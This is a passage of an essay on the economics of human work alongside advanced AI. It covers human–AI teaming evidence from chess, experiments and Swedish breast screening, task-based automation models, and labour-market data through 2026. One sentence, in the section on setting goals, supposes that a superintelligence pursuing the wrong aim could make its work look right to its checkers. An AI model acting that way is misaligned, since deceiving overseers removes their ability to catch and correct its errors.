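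The formula counts all mistakes as equally bad, though. If missing an error is ten times as bad as spoiling a correct answer, the same reviewer is worth having until the AI is more than 99 per cent accurate. So it can make sense to have a person check a very accurate system where a missed error could kill somebody, but much less sense where errors do little harm.

### How chess teams lost their advantage

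In chess, people went from helping computers to adding almost nothing within about twenty years. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in May 1997. He then proposed "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer but chooses the moves. He played the first such match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998, and it ended 3–3. Between 2005 and 2008, eight online "freestyle" tournaments let entrants use any help they liked. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the first, surprising those who had expected the grandmasters to do better.

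Human–computer chess teams, known as centaurs, beat both the best humans and the best machines, according to *Modeling the Centaur*. Players reported that they did some things better than their program, even though it was far stronger than they were. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan later used a stronger program, Stockfish 4, to compare the moves in 850 team performances with those in about as many performances by computers of the same years. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the move Stockfish preferred, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the computers' mistakes. The teams' lead was probably real, but it was less clear-cut than the popular story suggests.

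*What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post by the economist Tyler Cowen on the blog Marginal Revolution, describes what people contributed when they played chess with the help of programs. A person could steer a program away from pointless lines, manage its clock, and set traps in the openings that a rival program was known to play. It was most useful to run several programs, notice where they disagreed, and make them look harder at those positions. In about 2008 the best teams still outperformed programs playing alone in ninety-minute games. By 2013 some players thought the human no longer added anything at that speed but still helped when there was a day for each move. Cowen expected most of these advantages to shrink. When one program was weak in blocked positions and another was good at endgames, people had known which to trust, but that became harder to judge as all the programs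 approached perfection.

An engine playing alone won a 2017 freestyle tournament, and the best centaur came third. Programs then also took over choosing between programs. Cowen's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes a Google DeepMind system that combines up to ten differently trained versions of its chess program AlphaZero. The system switches approaches when one fails, and it plays better than AlphaZero alone.

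People could improve on engines for longest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the rules allow engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards, the 32nd world correspondence champion, describes how he used to win by out-researching his opponents. In one game, a respected book recommended castling on move 21, and the engines of the time also chose it because it kept an extra pawn. Edwards saw that the resulting endgame was a draw, found a rook move that led to a winning endgame instead, and won the game. Engines built on neural networks have since corrected most of these weaknesses. He thinks the main remaining chance to win is slow manoeuvring behind fixed pawns, and even that can fail. In the world final he had a plan that he believed would win, but it needed more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules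 would have made the game a draw by then.

Edwards won his title in a final in which 119 of 136 games were draws, according to Slashdot. The next final, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025, had 126 draws and ten wins. According to Tani's (2025) *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* for the correspondence federation, all ten wins came because one player, a former world champion, died. Ten players shared the title. In the final after that, every game finished by August 2026 was a draw, according to Tani's 2026 report. These results show that skilled people with years to think can hardly ever find a move that the opponent's engine can't answer. They don't compare a team with an engine alone, since each side had both a person and an engine.

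Human chess has become more popular than ever. The strongest version of Stockfish is rated nearly 800 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, according to Jacobs's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 800 points lower can expect to score about one point in a hundred games. Yet Chess.com has grown from 100 million members in December 2022 to more than 290 million, and the number of players with an official rating rose from about 352,000 in 2019 to over 500,000 in 2025, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Präsident des Weltschachverbands* ("President of the world chess federation"). Professionals use engines to prepare, and some now deliberately play slightly inferior moves that a human opponent will find awkward.

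Few chess players make a living from the game. Timur Turlov, president of the International Chess Federation, estimated in an interview that the top ten players live comfortably, about forty more get by, and nobody else makes a living from chess (Avsitidiysky, 2026, *‘Chess needs far more funding,’ says new FIDE chief Timur Turlov*). He presumably wasn't counting coaches and streamers. Those fifty or so players are about one in 10,000 rated players. In 2025, 26 players won more than $100,000 in prize money, according to Firstpost. Engines aren't to blame for this, because chess never employed many people. But tournaments ban engines during play, so human players never had to compete with them for prizes, a protection most workers don't have.

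### What the experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was the largest early review of human–AI teams. It covered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The review drew 370 comparisons from these experiments and expressed each as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of the typical spread of scores.

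On average, the human–AI teams outperformed people alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain, but did worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two, the people or the AI, did better alone. The authors call an improvement over people alone "human augmentation" and an improvement over the better of the two "human–AI synergy".

The average combines two opposite results, which fit the break-even formula. When people were better than the AI at a task, the team beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. The review describes an experiment in which similar participants worked on two tasks with AI that was 73 per cent accurate at each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55 per cent right and the team got 69, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone got 81 per cent and the team got 90. To reach that score, the bird team must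 have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors. The hotel-review team must have changed at least 5 per cent of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

The type of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where people picked from a fixed set of options, teams scored 0.27 below the better partner working alone. In creation tasks, such as writing or making images, they scored 0.19 above it. That gain came from only 34 comparisons and could have been chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. A likely reason for the difference is that partners can divide up creative work, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, both partners made the whole decision and the person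 then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments assigned each partner separate sub-tasks in advance.

This review is early, and most of the AI it covered was much weaker than today's. The same authors updated it in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers only generative AI. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and found 1,955 comparisons in 420 peer-reviewed papers. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 with outliers removed. This loss isn't clearly larger than in 2024, because the margins of error overlap, but it has persisted in an almost entirely new set of studies with quite different AI. Teams in which people and AI handled different sub-tasks did better, although the authors warn that these comparisons can't show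 that dividing the work was the cause.

The update has weaknesses. The authors checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and most of the experiments included no test of the AI alone. Peer review takes time, so the AI in these papers is probably older than the models people use now. That delay most likely makes the teams look better than they would with current models, since a stronger AI leaves less for the person to correct.

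Results from individual studies are mixed. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), people and AI models predicted how new ventures would turn out. Combining the best human expert's predictions with those of the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was no better than using the model alone, and no other pairing of a human with a model helped either. The researchers combined the predictions afterwards, so the partners never discussed them. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), by contrast, people made stock-ordering decisions after seeing advice from a language model, which had itself seen the output of a standard ordering algorithm. These teams scored about 10 per cent more than the better of the human-only and AI-only arrangements, although the result comes from only three test scenarios. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review, concludes that where AI is already stronger,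 adding a person has repeatedly made decisions worse unless the collaboration was carefully designed. One reason is that people discount the AI's advice when it is right.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Medicine has one of the best-tested examples of a person and an AI system working well together. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading breast X-rays between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, AI software scored each scan for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10, with the software supporting them as they read.

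Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI-supported group and 73.8 per cent in the control group, while the share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5 per cent in both, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reported that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without AI, with 44 per cent less reading for radiologists. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay (2026). The trial was designed to show that AI support was no worse on this measure, and it did, but the 12 per cent reduction was not statistically significant.

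The trial compared radiologists using AI to radiologists working without it, so it found what Vaccaro and colleagues call augmentation. No group had the AI read scans alone, so the trial couldn't test for synergy. The AI also replaced some human work, since in most cases it removed the need for a second reader.

Other studies have looked at AI alone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system, tested on 115,973 past scans from the British health service, caught 54.1 per cent of cancers, against 43.7 per cent for the first human reader, but cleared slightly fewer healthy women. These figures compare the system with a single reader, not with a pair of readers or a reader using AI. Both detection rates are far lower than in the Swedish trial, partly because this study also counted cancers found up to 39 months later.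 *ESR Essentials*, practice recommendations from European breast radiologists, cites a review in which AI alone outperformed radiologists in laboratory reading tests but was about equal to them on ordinary screening scans.

When a person and an AI perform about equally well, a team of both can do better than either alone, because they make different mistakes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian screening data, the version of the software used in the Swedish trial gave its highest score to 45 per cent of interval cancers, which the radiologists had not caught. It did not give that score to about 13 per cent of the cancers that screening did detect. Many healthy women also get a high score, so it isn't a diagnosis, but it shows a radiologist where to look again. A newer version missed only about 6.5 per cent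 of the screen-detected cancers in this way, so on that measure the radiologists already have less to add.

### What could a person add to a superintelligence?

A person who makes different mistakes from an AI can improve on its answers only if someone can tell which of them is wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 99 per cent of yes-or-no questions and a person on 80 per cent, and that their errors are independent. In 1,000 questions, the AI will be wrong on about 10, and the person will be right on about 8 of those, so a judge who always knew whom to believe could remove four-fifths of the AI's errors. But the two will disagree on about 206 questions, and the AI will be right on about 198 of them. Without further evidence about who is right, the best policy is to go with the AI every time, so the person adds nothing.

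Confidence can supply that evidence if people are sure of themselves mainly when they are right. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) tested this on image-labelling data. Teams gained 2.1 per cent when the partners were about equally good at judging their own reliability, and 5.8 per cent when they differed most. The requirements for a gain are strict, however. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that on several real-world forecasting benchmarks, the errors of current models aren't related to people's errors in the way a team needs. Prompting the models to err differently from people helped little.

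People would find it harder to improve on a superintelligence's work, because it would make few errors and they might not recognise them. Relying on AI could also erode the skills people need to review its work. Other machines can make different errors from the first system's, as the programs in DeepMind's chess team did, and can do the job more cheaply than people. People might still catch mistakes that AI systems share because of similar training, but developers could choose to reduce that overlap.

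Private information is a better reason to include people. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) reviews work that lists four possible sources of gain from teaming: different information, different objectives, different models of the world, and different abilities to act. Chess offers little of the first two, because both players see the whole board and the rules fix the aim. In other settings, a patient knows where it hurts, and a manager may know what they promised a customer over lunch. A superintelligence could not work these things out from public data.

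A superintelligence could ask people for information that only they have. A patient, for example, can describe the pain without needing to review the diagnosis, so private information makes people useful as sources more than as collaborators. Sensors and recordings would also reduce what only people know, if people allowed them. A person's own experiences and preferences would be the hardest to capture this way, although a machine that had watched someone for years might predict their choices quite well.

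Setting goals is different, because an answer is only right or wrong relative to some aim. If a family wants a quiet house more than a large one, an architect with superhuman skill who sacrifices quiet for size has got it wrong. People could keep this role however accurate the AI is, as long as it pursues the goals they give it. If it doesn't, someone has to notice, which is the hardest form of the reviewer's problem, since a superintelligence pursuing the wrong aim could presumably make its work look right to the people checking it.

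Setting goals also takes little labour. An afternoon is enough for a family to tell an architect what it wants, so people who only set goals for machines would still need another source of income.

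## When does automation raise the demand for human work, and what has AI done so far?

When a firm takes people off a task because AI does it better without them, it may still need people for the rest of the work, and sometimes more of them than before. Economists have a fairly precise account of when this happens, and they can check it against two centuries of evidence from earlier machines. The evidence on modern AI covers only about four years.

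### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a list of tasks. Making a shirt takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, marketing and transport, and a firm uses either people or capital (machines and software) for each. The model places the tasks on a line from N − 1 to N, with those that suit people best at the right-hand end. Capital does everything to the left of a point I, and people do the rest. Automation moves I to the right, which leaves people with fewer tasks, while an invention that creates new work for people moves N to the right, which gives them more. In the simplest version of the model, the labour share equals N − I, the fraction of tasks that people do.

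Employers' total spending on labour is output multiplied by the labour share. Automation takes tasks away from people, which lowers the labour share (the displacement effect). But it also makes production cheaper, which raises output and with it the demand for the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). If automation cut the labour share from 60 to 54 per cent, output would have to grow by more than 11 per cent for total spending on labour to rise.

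Automation hurts workers more when it raises productivity only a little. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies that do this "so-so" and give automated customer service as an example. It displaces the people who used to answer the phone, but it works so poorly that the economy gains little. A machine that did the same job very well and at almost no cost would displace no more people, and customers could spend the savings on other things that people make. Superintelligence would help workers in this way only if people still made some of those other things.

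The third force in the model is new tasks, which bring labour back into production. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread through American farming between 1850 and 1870, labour's share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 per cent. Work moved to industry, where labour's share was already higher. New jobs for machinists, engineers and clerks then raised industry's labour share from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent by 1890.

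They estimate that displacement reduced the demand for labour in the United States by 0.48 per cent a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 per cent, so the two effects almost cancelled out. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced demand by 0.70 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.35 per cent. Productivity also grew more slowly, and growth in total pay per head of population fell from 2.5 per cent a year in the first period to 1.33 per cent in the second.

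However, Acemoglu and Restrepo infer displacement rather than counting tasks. They assume it occurred wherever an industry's labour share fell by more than changes in wages and machine prices would explain, so anything else that cuts the labour share, such as weaker unions, would look like automation in their figures.

### How the bank tellers' story ended

Economists who doubt that machines cause mass unemployment often cite bank tellers, an example from Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015). The total number of teller jobs did not fall when cash machines took over tellers' most common tasks, paying out cash and accepting deposits. American banks began installing the machines in the 1970s and sped up in the mid-1990s, until there were more than 400,000. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers needed to run a branch in the average urban market fell from 20 to 13. But this made branches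 cheaper to run, and banks competing for customers opened 43 per cent more of them in urban areas. Tellers also spent more time on work that machines couldn't do, such as getting to know small-business customers and selling them loans.

Bessen gives a more extreme case from the nineteenth century. Power looms removed 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers rose, so people must have bought something like fifty times as much cloth. Hand-loom weavers still lost their trade, which shows that demand for an occupation can grow while the people who used to do it suffer.

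Teller jobs grew because banks opened more branches, but they have since declined. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that the number of tellers has fallen by nearly 30 per cent since 2010, and advertisements for the job by almost two-thirds. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, 339,200 people held the job in 2025, and the bureau expects 13 per cent fewer by 2035. Customers now deposit cheques with their phones, so banks need fewer branches, and newer cash machines can do tasks such as issuing debit cards.

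Automating part of the bank teller's job with cash machines protected the rest of it only while customers wanted many more branches and branches still needed tellers. Both conditions held for a few decades, but neither was guaranteed to last. Cash machines complemented branches, whereas phones let customers bank without visiting one.

### Easy tasks and expert tasks

The number of jobs is a poor measure of how automation has affected workers. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect depends on whether a machine takes over the easy or the hard parts of an occupation. If it takes over the easy parts, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people can do it and they can charge more. If it takes over the hard parts, more people qualify and pay falls.

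Autor and Thompson tested this across more than 300 occupations from 1980 to 2018, according to MIT Sloan. They found that wages rose and employment fell where automation had removed inexpert tasks, and the opposite happened where it had removed expert tasks. Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers, who used to be paid for their detailed knowledge of the streets. Satellite navigation made that knowledge available to anyone with a car, so there are now many more drivers and they earn less.

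Judged by the number of jobs, satellite navigation looks good for taxi drivers, but it destroyed the value of what they knew. Thompson also sees an opportunity, because people will be able to enter professions whose hardest parts used to keep them out. That would benefit the newcomers. But if AI makes a profession easy enough for anyone to enter, its members are left with only the parts that anyone can do, and a slightly better AI could do those too.

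### A worked example of a bottleneck

A small example shows why wages can rise for a long time as machines improve and then drop. Suppose an economy only inspects buildings, which takes written reports (X1) and site visits (X2). Output is X1·X2/(X1 + X2), half the harmonic mean that Imas and colleagues used for their coders and writers, so plenty of reports can't make up for a lack of visits. The inspectors supply one unit of labour in total and can do both tasks, while machines can only write reports.

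Without machines, the inspectors split their time evenly between reports and visits and produce 0.5 × 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.25. As machine work increases, they write fewer reports and make more visits, so that the total work on each stays equal. Once there is one unit of machine work, they only visit sites. From then on, with M units of machine work, output is M/(M + 1) and the wage, the extra output from a little more labour, is (M/(M + 1))².

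| Machine work | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 90% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 99% |
| 9, and machines can also visit sites | 2.50 | 0.25 | 10% |

As machine work rises from zero to one unit, output doubles but the inspectors' wage stays at 0.25, so the owners of the machines receive the whole gain. The wage then more than triples as machine work rises from one unit to nine, because reports have become abundant and visits now limit output. It approaches 1 but can't pass it, since one unit of visits supports at most one unit of output.

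Then the machines learn to visit sites. Output jumps from 0.90 to 2.50, and the wage falls from 0.81 to 0.25, which is what the inspectors earned before there were any machines. It could fall further. Like the coders' pay once AI agents matched their skills, the wage can't stay above the cost of building and running one more copy of the worker. If a copy cost 0.05, firms would keep adding copies until something else, such as land or electricity, ran short, and pay would sink towards 0.05. (Restrepo's model of AGI has the same ceiling on pay.)

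The good years also depended on the inspectors being able to switch tasks. In the economy with nine units of machine work, someone who could only write reports would have earned 0.01, the same as a unit of machine writing. Jackson and Kanik (2026) find a similar split in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, using a fuller model in which people also build the AI. Pay falls for workers whose tasks AI can do, such as routine coders. Pay rises in line with national income for workers AI helps but can't replace, and faster than that for the engineers who build it. Everyone in this model stays employed, so the harm would show up in wages, not unemployment.

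Jackson and Kanik assume from the start which workers AI can replace. They treat doctors, teachers and managers as safe from replacement, which is reasonable for the AI they have in mind. A superintelligence would make more workers replaceable, and the outcome would then depend on whether there were any it couldn't replace.

### Is there a hardest human task?

Korinek and Suh (2024) study this question for a whole economy in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They break jobs into very small "atomistic" tasks, such as reading the expression on a student's face, and rank them by how much compute a machine needs to do them. As compute grows, machines can do tasks higher in the ranking. In their model, if the ranking has no upper limit and enough tasks lie far up it, people always have something left to do and wages can rise forever. If there is a hardest task, machines eventually reach it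 and wages collapse.

One reason to expect a limit on how hard human tasks can be is that the brain is a finite computer. One objection is that people keep inventing new kinds of work, as Acemoglu and Restrepo stress. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs only recombine old atomistic tasks. For example, a prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, decides what result to aim for, writes something, reads the response and judges whether to try again. People did all of this long before language models existed. If this is right, a new job helps workers only if it includes some task that machines can't yet do, and an economy could keep creating new kinds of jobs that machines do entirely.

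Korinek and Suh then simulate four futures. At the start, machines do about 61 per cent of tasks and labour gets 66 per cent of income. In these simulations, tasks substitute for each other exactly as easily as reports and visits do in the inspection example.

In the "business as usual" scenario, machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages roughly keep up, much as in the past century. In two AGI scenarios, machines take over every task within twenty years or within five, the range that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave for AGI in 2023. In the twenty-year case, wages grow slightly, then collapse before the twenty years are up. In the five-year case, they collapse after about three years. In the fourth scenario, AI rapidly automates a large batch of tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse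 in this case too, but recover from about the ninth year, once investment has caught up. By the model's formulas, wages after the collapse are a little over a third of their starting level.

Wages collapse before full automation because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. Eventually there are so many workers for each task that labour is no longer scarcer than capital, and the wage drops to what a machine earns. With the simulated economy's initial capital, this would happen when machines could do about 82 per cent of tasks. Investment delays the collapse because people's work is worth more when it has more capital to complement.

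Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation, even if the list of tasks never ends. With the numbers in Korinek and Suh's model, long-run wages grow fastest when machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18 per cent a year, wages fall to the machine's level and stay there.

That model is optimistic for workers in one respect, because it assumes the economy can build machines without limit. When Korinek and Suh add a resource that can't be reproduced, such as minerals, and assume it earns a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after about twenty-five. These numbers aren't forecasts, but an endless supply of human tasks may not be enough to keep wages high if machines and people compete for the same scarce materials.

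### Jobs and layoffs to late 2026

Economy-wide figures show little sign of collapse. Unemployment in the United States was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although HRD America reported that hiring had stalled and payrolls had shrunk by 6,000. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a country with more than 150 million jobs. Goldman also estimates that construction tied to data centres has added 319,000 jobs above trend.

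Layoff counts are weak evidence in either direction. Companies may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, or not mention it for fear of bad publicity. The counts also miss jobs that firms decided not to advertise.

The effect of AI so far seems to be fewer jobs than there would otherwise have been. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how far a language model could take over their tasks, and divides them into fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent. It rose by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there has been no widespread loss of jobs.

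Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and basic pay has hardly changed.

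Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and complements tacit knowledge, which comes with practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. This fits Autor and Thompson's account, in which a job that loses its simpler tasks employs fewer people, though the higher pay they would expect for those who remain hasn't appeared. Hiring fewer beginners could also reduce the future supply of experienced workers.

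### What else could explain the gap?

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) states the main objection in its title. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times, especially around the pandemic. They reply that the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that young workers in them have since fallen below it.

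Others blame the sharp rise in interest rates, which discouraged hiring. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues agreed that rates affect employment overall but found that they poorly explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the gap shrinks when the analysis accounts for how much schooling each occupation requires. Graduates might be struggling for some reason unrelated to AI. Or AI might be hurting them because it is good at what universities teach, in which case accounting for education removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data can't distinguish between these explanations.

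The sample is also limited to firms that existed throughout the period, and it over-represents large firms and exposed occupations. The gap is smaller in national surveys, though US Census Bureau records show a similar pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write in their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%* (2026), that they don't regard any single study as definitive. AI has likely caused some of the decline, but the 19 per cent gap probably overstates its effect.

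Perhaps the best evidence that AI is involved in the fall in young workers' employment comes from how people use it. Anthropic's Economic Index matches requests to the company's model, Claude, with the tasks in each occupation. It classifies them as automating, where the model does the task for the user, or augmenting, where the two work on it together. Young workers' employment has fallen mainly in occupations where most use is automating. In occupations where most use is augmenting, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern.

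However, the index records only what users did, not how their employers responded. Someone who works with Claude to write a report in half the time counts as augmented, but a firm with a fixed number of reports to write may need half as many writers. The index also covers only one company's customers. The index's March 2025 release covered only Claude's consumer application, while later releases also include requests from software that businesses build on the model.

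### From 2.5 to 41 per cent of freelance projects

Employment data show what firms have done with AI so far, which lags behind what AI can do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measured AI's ability to replace people more directly, by giving agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do and counting how often the result was judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, running at high effort, and about 21 per cent for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

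That is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months, to 41 per cent. A client who used the best model for everything would still receive substandard work on nearly three projects in five, and would need somebody who could tell which ones. Freelance projects are easier to hand over than most jobs because they come with a written brief and end with something a client can inspect, whereas an employee's work includes noticing what nobody put in the brief. Still, after such a fast rise, the remaining difficulty could look small quite soon, and a client can switch from a freelancer to a machine without reorganising anything.

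### Does slow deployment protect people?

Arvind Narayanan thinks the gap between what AI can do and its effect on employment will last for decades. He made the case in a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). The publication is named after an essay he wrote with Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread as other powerful technologies have, not that its effects will be minor. They compare it to the Industrial Revolution.

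Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products such as coding agents, early adopters learn to use these products, and finally organisations restructure around them. He thinks this last stage takes decades and has not really started, even in software engineering.

Narayanan's precedent is the electric factory. Steam-powered factories used one huge engine to drive their machines through gears and belts. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came when they realised that electricity can go wherever a machine needs it, and laid out the factory around the assembly line. That took forty years and required new labour laws and new ways of training, hiring and firing workers. Narayanan expects AI agents, which companies now advertise as drop-in replacements for employees, to follow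 the same pattern. He concludes that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

Low unemployment in 2026, despite the fast rise in the Remote Labor Index, fits this account. Slow deployment would also help workers in Korinek and Suh's model, where wages hold up if investment has time to keep pace with automation. But firms can stop hiring without reorganising. If Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right about the cause, young workers felt the effects of AI within about three years, well before anyone had worked out AI's equivalent of the assembly line.

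Recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's "intelligence explosion", is a harder test for Narayanan's framework. He says the framework holds "unless and until" some such discontinuity makes future effects unlike past ones. He takes the possibility seriously but isn't "losing sleep over it".

Part of his confidence seems justified. Suppose AI would normally need three years of research, two of product development and twenty of adaptation. If self-improvement eliminated the first five years, the change would still take twenty, because adaptation would limit the pace as site visits did for the inspectors.

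But the inspectors were protected only until machines could visit sites. Electricity couldn't redesign a factory, whereas much of the adaptation that AI requires is cognitive work, such as redesigning procedures, rewriting old software and training staff. Genewein and colleagues give the example of AI moving a 500,000-line program to another language in under two weeks, the kind of job that has kept large organisations on outdated systems for years. A superintelligence would, by definition, be better than the best consultants at working out how a firm should use it. But construction would still take time, legislatures would still work at their own speed, and people may refuse to trust a system however good it is. So Narayanan has a strong argument that replacement wouldn't happen overnight, but a weaker one that it would take forty years. The history of the electric factory doesn't show whether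 people would have work at the end.

Korinek and Suh's model includes a form of self-improvement in which machines also do research. Once machines do enough of both research and production, technology and output in the model grow faster and faster and become infinite in finite time, though real growth would run into shortages of energy and materials first. Wages rise as well, because every discovery in the model makes an hour of human work more productive by the same proportion as an hour of machine work. Discoveries that mainly improved the machines would raise wages much less.

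### Why the data so far cannot settle the question

In the building-inspection economy, wages rose as machine work grew from one unit to nine, then fell by more than two-thirds when machines became able to visit sites. An economist who had only the earlier wages would have concluded that automation was good for inspectors. Those wages reflected how scarce visits were and contained no information about how hard visits would be to automate.

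The real data have the same weakness. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages rise at first both under business as usual and on the twenty-year path to AGI, so a few years of rising wages are consistent with either. Fewer jobs for young workers could also be either the beginning of a general decline or the start of a burst of automation from which wages later recover.

History is also limited as evidence about superintelligence. Every case in the historical record, from the power loom to the cash machine, involves a machine that was good at a few things, whereas a superintelligence would be good at nearly everything. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that people stayed employed through earlier waves of technology because their abilities were general. A weaver or a farmhand could learn to do something the new machine couldn't.

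The tasks that AI still fails would provide more informative evidence. If the freelance projects that Claude Fable 5.2 failed have something in common, and the next several models fail at the same ones, that would suggest a long tail of work that is hard to automate. If each new model instead succeeds at another large share of them, and no type of project remains out of reach, then the ranking of human tasks probably has a top that machines are approaching.

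## Could people still earn a living if machines did every task better?

Suppose machines can do everything better than people, including any new jobs that arise. People could still find paid work because machine time would be limited, and a machine cooking dinner could not do something else at the same time. Economists call this comparative advantage: the ability to do a task while giving up less of other work than another producer would, even one who is better at everything. The principle is sound, but it shows only that people would have something worth doing, not that the work would pay enough for food.

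### What a human-made meal is worth

Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The machine gives up 10 reports for every meal it cooks, whereas the person gives up only one, so the person should cook. Each human-made meal saves six minutes of machine time, enough for 10 reports, and the machine's owner gains by hiring the person at any wage below 10 reports an hour. Someone who could write only one report an hour alone may earn up to ten times that by working alongside a machine that is better at everything. Trade between countries raises pay in much the same way. Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world, to take an example from Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*

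Now suppose machines learn to cook 100 meals an hour. A human-made meal then saves only 36 seconds of machine time, enough for one report, so the cap on the wage falls to one report an hour, even though the person cooks as well as before. The person had been gaining because the machine was far better at writing reports than at cooking, and now it is equally good at both.

Working with people could also take up machine time. In the first economy, a cook who needed six minutes of instruction and checking every hour would save the machine no time. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, described a related problem in a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. If a person did one-tenth of a job, and did it more slowly or less well than the AI doing the rest, they could delay or worsen the finished product, so a firm might prefer to leave them out.

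### Noah Smith's optimistic version

The economist Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may someday beat people at every task, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs. Suppose that in an hour, some amount of compute could produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times better at seeing patients, but the compute produces $1,000 more in engineering, so the human doctor sees the patient. AI needs compute and the doctor doesn't, so she keeps her job as long as compute is scarce. Smith adds that if AI made society very rich, people might happily pay $300 for a haircut.

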